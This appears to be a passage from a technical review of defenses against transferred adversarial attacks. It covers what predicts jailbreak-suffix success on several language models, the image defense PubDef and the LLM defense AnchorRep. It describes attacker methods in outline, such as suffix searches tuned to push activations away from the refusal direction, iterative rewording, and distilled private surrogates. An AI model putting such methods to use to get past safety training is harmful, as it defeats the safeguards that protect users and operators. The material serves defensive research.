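The numbers are changes in the log-odds of success for an increase of one standard deviation in each measure. When the other measures are average, a suffix with one standard deviation more push has about 21 times the odds of success on Qwen and about three times the odds on Llama 3.2. Push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was the better predictor. The effect of refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2 was too small to distinguish from zero.

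On each of the four models, similarity between requests explained less than 5 percent of the variation in how well a suffix built for one request worked on another. Wertheizer and colleagues similarly found that, on Mistral-7B, suffixes built for cybercrime requests succeeded on 48 percent of other cybercrime requests and 79 percent of requests about other illegal acts. An operator should therefore assume that a suffix in circulation can work on requests about any subject.

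Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two, followed the same pattern on Qwen, and the three measures explained 35 percent of the variation. So few suffixes from Qwen succeeded on Llama 3.2 that the analysis found no clear effects.

### Changing the predictors

These are correlations, and a large push could partly result from a suffix's success instead of causing it. Once a suffix gets a model to comply, by whatever means, the activations will probably look less like those of a refusal. To test for causation, Ball and colleagues deliberately changed the measures.

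They first reworded each request in ten ways. Wordings with higher refusal connectivity, meaning that their activations pointed more strongly in the refusal direction, were slightly harder to jailbreak. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so refusal connectivity accounted for about 1 and 3 percent of the variation in jailbreak success between wordings.

They then changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 so that it also favored a larger push. The unmodified search succeeded in 552 of 40,000 trials. The best of six modified versions succeeded in 855, and the worst in 373. Favoring orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 trials at best and lowered them to two at worst.

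Push is therefore probably one cause of success, but deliberately increasing it raised the success rate only from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Even that gain somewhat overstates the effect, because it comes from the best of six settings. An operator could use the refusal direction to study known suffixes, but these experiments give no reason to expect that controlling it alone would greatly change τ.

### PubDef: training against public surrogates

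Researchers working on images have lowered transfer rates much more by training a classifier on the transferred inputs. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PUBDEF* to defend against transfer attacks from public models because these attacks remain possible after an operator has taken the usual precautions, such as keeping the weights secret, limiting queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns. One of the researchers, David Wagner, had also worked on the detector of Chen and colleagues, which does not stop them either.

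PubDef is a training method for that remaining threat. It assumes an attacker who can download every public model for the task and submit one or more finished inputs, but cannot train or adjust a model or run a query attack. Sitawarin and colleagues chose these strong restrictions partly because they expect other defenses to handle the excluded attacks.

They describe the contest as a game in which the attacker picks a public surrogate and an attack method, and the defender picks a classifier. The defender's payoff is the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures, which the attacker tries to minimize.

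In a small version of the game, the attacker has four surrogates and one method. The defender trains four classifiers, each against one surrogate, and chooses among them at random. If both sides play as well as possible, the defender classifies 73.0 percent of pictures correctly. A defender who instead trains one classifier against all four surrogates does much better, with accuracy between 90.4 and 96.3 percent against each. The training minimizes

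$$\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L\big(f(x_i),y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and xᵢ is the picture after attack i has altered it. L measures the classifier's error, and the weights πᵢ set how much each attack counts. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategy in this larger game, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried several simple weightings. On the smaller datasets, drawing one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

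PubDef resembles the ensemble adversarial training of Chen and colleagues, since the altered pictures come from other networks. It differs in how it chooses them. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by how their developers had trained them:

- ordinary training;
- adversarial training that limits the largest change to any pixel value;
- adversarial training that limits the overall size of the change;
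- training to withstand corrupted images.

PubDef uses one surrogate from each group. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it uses three in total, because public models from the third group were hard to find.

The choice of groups matters much more than the number of surrogates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst attack fell from 88.6 to 56.9 percent when the researchers left out the corruption group, and to 60.1 percent when they left out the third group. Training against all 24 surrogates instead of four raised accuracy by only about one point. These results fit Suya and colleagues' earlier finding that inputs built on one type of surrogate often fail against a target trained in another way.

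### Results against 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public surrogates with 11 attack methods, which gave 264 untargeted attacks on each dataset. The last column shows accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most. The rows for adversarial training show the most robust public model of the same design.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the worst attack |
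|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Calculating transfer rates from these accuracies requires excluding the pictures that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy falls from 96.1 to 88.6 percent. If the attack corrects none of the original errors, it fools the classifier on 7.8 percent of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The same calculation gives 33 percent on CIFAR-100 and 20 percent on ImageNet. Against the normally trained classifiers, the transfer rate τ is 100 percent, so a defense that counts queries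 cannot provide any robustness. With PubDef, the maximum robustness rises to 92, 67 and 80 percent on the three datasets, respectively.

PubDef loses 0.2 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on ImageNet and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. The ensemble adversarial training that Chen and colleagues tested lost almost 7 points on CIFAR-10. PubDef also takes less computing time than ordinary adversarial training, because the operator can prepare the altered pictures once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that it takes about half as much time for 50 rounds of training.

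The classifiers were trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. The other attacks lowered accuracy by a further 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that transferred alterations occupy only a small part of the space of possible alterations, so a few examples can represent the rest. Their measurements support this for adversarially trained surrogates, which produced alterations in partly similar directions. But normally trained surrogates produced alterations in almost unrelated directions (average cosine similarity 0.04), so the explanation is at best incomplete.

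Newer attacks could do better than these 11 methods, since a better search alone greatly raised success in the tests on commercial multimodal models. Sitawarin and colleagues tried attacks built on four surrogates at once, but these were no stronger than the best attack built on one surrogate. They did not test a search over surrogate weights like that of Cai and colleagues.

The most serious limitation is that an attacker may train a private surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect suitable pictures, label them by hand or with the target's answers, and use a model trained on them to build attack inputs. An attacker could also apply PubDef to another network, since the method and code are public. None of the 264 attacks used a private surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raise transfer to robust targets, which suggests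 that the rates above could rise considerably.

PubDef also covers only attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. It offers no protection if the weights leak, because an attacker who has them can reduce accuracy to zero.

### Accuracy under repeated queries

PubDef does little to stop query attacks, and Sitawarin and colleagues intend operators to combine it with another defense. They tested a combination on CIFAR-10 against the Square attack, which tries random changes to square patches and needs the target's probabilities. The other defense adds random noise to every input, which makes the target's answers less useful for choosing the next change.

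| Training | Added noise | Unaltered pictures | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Normal | Stronger | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial | None | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial | Stronger | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | None | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | Weaker | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| PubDef | Stronger | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

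Without noise, 1,000 queries reduce PubDef's accuracy to 8.8 percent, far below that of the adversarially trained model. Adding noise raises accuracy after the attack to between 75.6 and 79.8 percent, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 3.5 to 7.2 points, so the complete defense loses much more accuracy on them than PubDef alone does. With the stronger noise, PubDef is about one point more accurate than the adversarially trained model after 1,000 queries and about four points more accurate on unaltered pictures.

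A stateful defense could replace the noise without altering honest users' pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test that combination, but their results allow an estimate of the best case. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier would get wrong, including its ordinary errors, if a detector blocked every useful query after the first submission. The attacker uses whichever tested method works better.

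| Training | No query defense | Perfect query detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| PubDef | 91.2% | 11.4% |

A perfect query detector does not help the normally trained classifier, because the best transfer attack already succeeds without queries. PubDef alone helps little, because the attacker can use queries instead. Used together, PubDef and the detector prevent almost nine in ten errors.

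A real detector would do worse than this. PubDef without a detector might also do worse, because an attacker could start the queries from a failed transferred input, which the Square tests do not cover. The transfer attacks and the query attack also have to come from the same kind of attacker. Someone who can train a private surrogate could succeed more than 11.4 percent of the time without triggering the detector.

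### AnchorRep: a counterpart for language models

Wertheizer and colleagues designed AnchorRep to lower the transfer rate of jailbreak suffixes. Unlike PubDef, which trains on finished attacks, AnchorRep uses none. The researchers aim to make the model represent harmful requests differently from how other models do, on the theory that suffixes transfer because models share these representations.

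The operator chooses a second model as an anchor and leaves it unchanged. Both models process the same harmful requests, and the operator records how similar each pair of requests looks inside each model. If K₁ and K₂ are the two tables of similarities, after subtracting their row and column averages, the centered kernel alignment is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_1^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_2^2)}}$$

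where tr is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The training lowers this score, which pushes the defended model's representations away from the anchor's. Other parts of the training pull harmful requests towards the refusal direction and keep the model's behavior on harmless text close to the original. The training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card and needs only 30 harmful requests, plus a few hundred harmless and borderline ones.

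The researchers tested five open models with 2,000 suffix attacks built on 20 models. They also attacked each model directly, using its weights. The table gives attack success before and after the training. The last column covers TAP, an attack that repeatedly rewords a request in response to the target's answers.

| Model | Suffixes from 20 models | Suffixes built on the target itself | Repeated rewording |
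|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% → 1.1% | 76% → 40% | 58% → 58% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% → 0.0% | 86% → 54% | 70% → 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% → 0.4% | 2% → 2% | 50% → 42% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.3% → 0.0% | 54% → 42% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1% → 1.0% | 42% → 10% | 14% → 12% |

Only Mistral's transfer rate was high enough to fall much. It fell by about 35 points, which raises the largest share of attacks that a query-counting defense could stop from 64 to nearly 99 percent. The other four models started below 3 percent, so their drop to near zero is only weak evidence that the method works.

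The small changes also depend on who judges the answers. For Llama-3, the automatic judge counted slightly more successes after the training (2.9 percent) than before (2.5 percent). The improvement appeared only when the researchers reviewed answers by hand. Some of the answers they reclassified were fluent but useless, such as a description of an imaginary mind-reading device. Other tables in the same paper list 1.1 percent for the trained Llama-3 instead of 0.4 percent.

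On a second set of harmful requests, Mistral's rate fell from 11.8 to 2.0 percent, while Qwen's rose from 5.4 to 6.4 percent.

### The cost of AnchorRep and the reason it works

Other training methods had already lowered Mistral's transfer rate to between 1 and 2 percent. One of them, Circuit Breakers, reached 1.0 percent but turned 22.1 percent of the model's answers to a set of harmless requests into gibberish. AnchorRep produced no gibberish on the same test, so its main advantage over these methods is that it spoils fewer answers for honest users, rather than that it lowers τ further.

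The side effects still vary by model and test. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 22.1 to 26.2 percent in one test and fell from 18 to 10 percent in another. Vicuna's rose in both tests, from 23.6 to 36.4 percent in the second. Vicuna's transfer rate was only 2.9 percent to begin with, so lowering it may not justify the extra refusals.

Wertheizer and colleagues credit the results to the repulsion from the anchor, but one of their own experiments casts doubt on that explanation. When they removed the repulsion and kept the rest of the training, no suffix transferred to Mistral, although the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 32.4 points. On requests carrying suffixes, the alignment with the anchor was almost the same without the repulsion (0.36) as with it (0.35). The terms that teach refusal may therefore be what stops the suffixes,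 while the repulsion, at the right strength, limits refusals of harmless requests.

Sitawarin and colleagues found a similar result for images when they adapted the method of Yang and colleagues to give a classifier gradients unlike those of public models. The classifier's accuracy under the worst transfer attack on CIFAR-10 was 49.9 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for PubDef. In both cases, training the model to respond correctly seems to have mattered more than making it different from the surrogates.

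### The case for combining the defenses

AnchorRep's training lowered attack success in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack. The attacks that use the model's weights are a demanding test, but an operator who keeps the weights secret does not face most of them. That operator still faces repeated rewording, which needs only the target's answers and succeeded on 58 percent of requests to Mistral both before and after the training. AnchorRep therefore needs a defense against queries, as PubDef does.

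The transfer tests also used only nonsense suffixes, so they do not show whether AnchorRep would stop readable templates like those of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues. There is reason to doubt it, because the rewording attack persisted. An operator should measure τ separately for readable text before relying on the ceiling of nearly 99 percent.

Attackers who know about the training could also build better surrogates. Wertheizer and colleagues note that someone who knows the anchor might find suffixes that avoid its influence. They trained versions of Llama-3 with two anchors to make this harder, but did not run the attack. Neither their experiments nor those on PubDef included a surrogate trained to imitate the defended model.

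An attacker can obtain such a surrogate by distillation. The operator might notice the volume of harmless questions that distillation requires, or an unusual number of new accounts. If it noticed neither, the finished input's chance of success could be well above the 7.8 percent measured for PubDef or the 1.1 percent measured for AnchorRep on Mistral.
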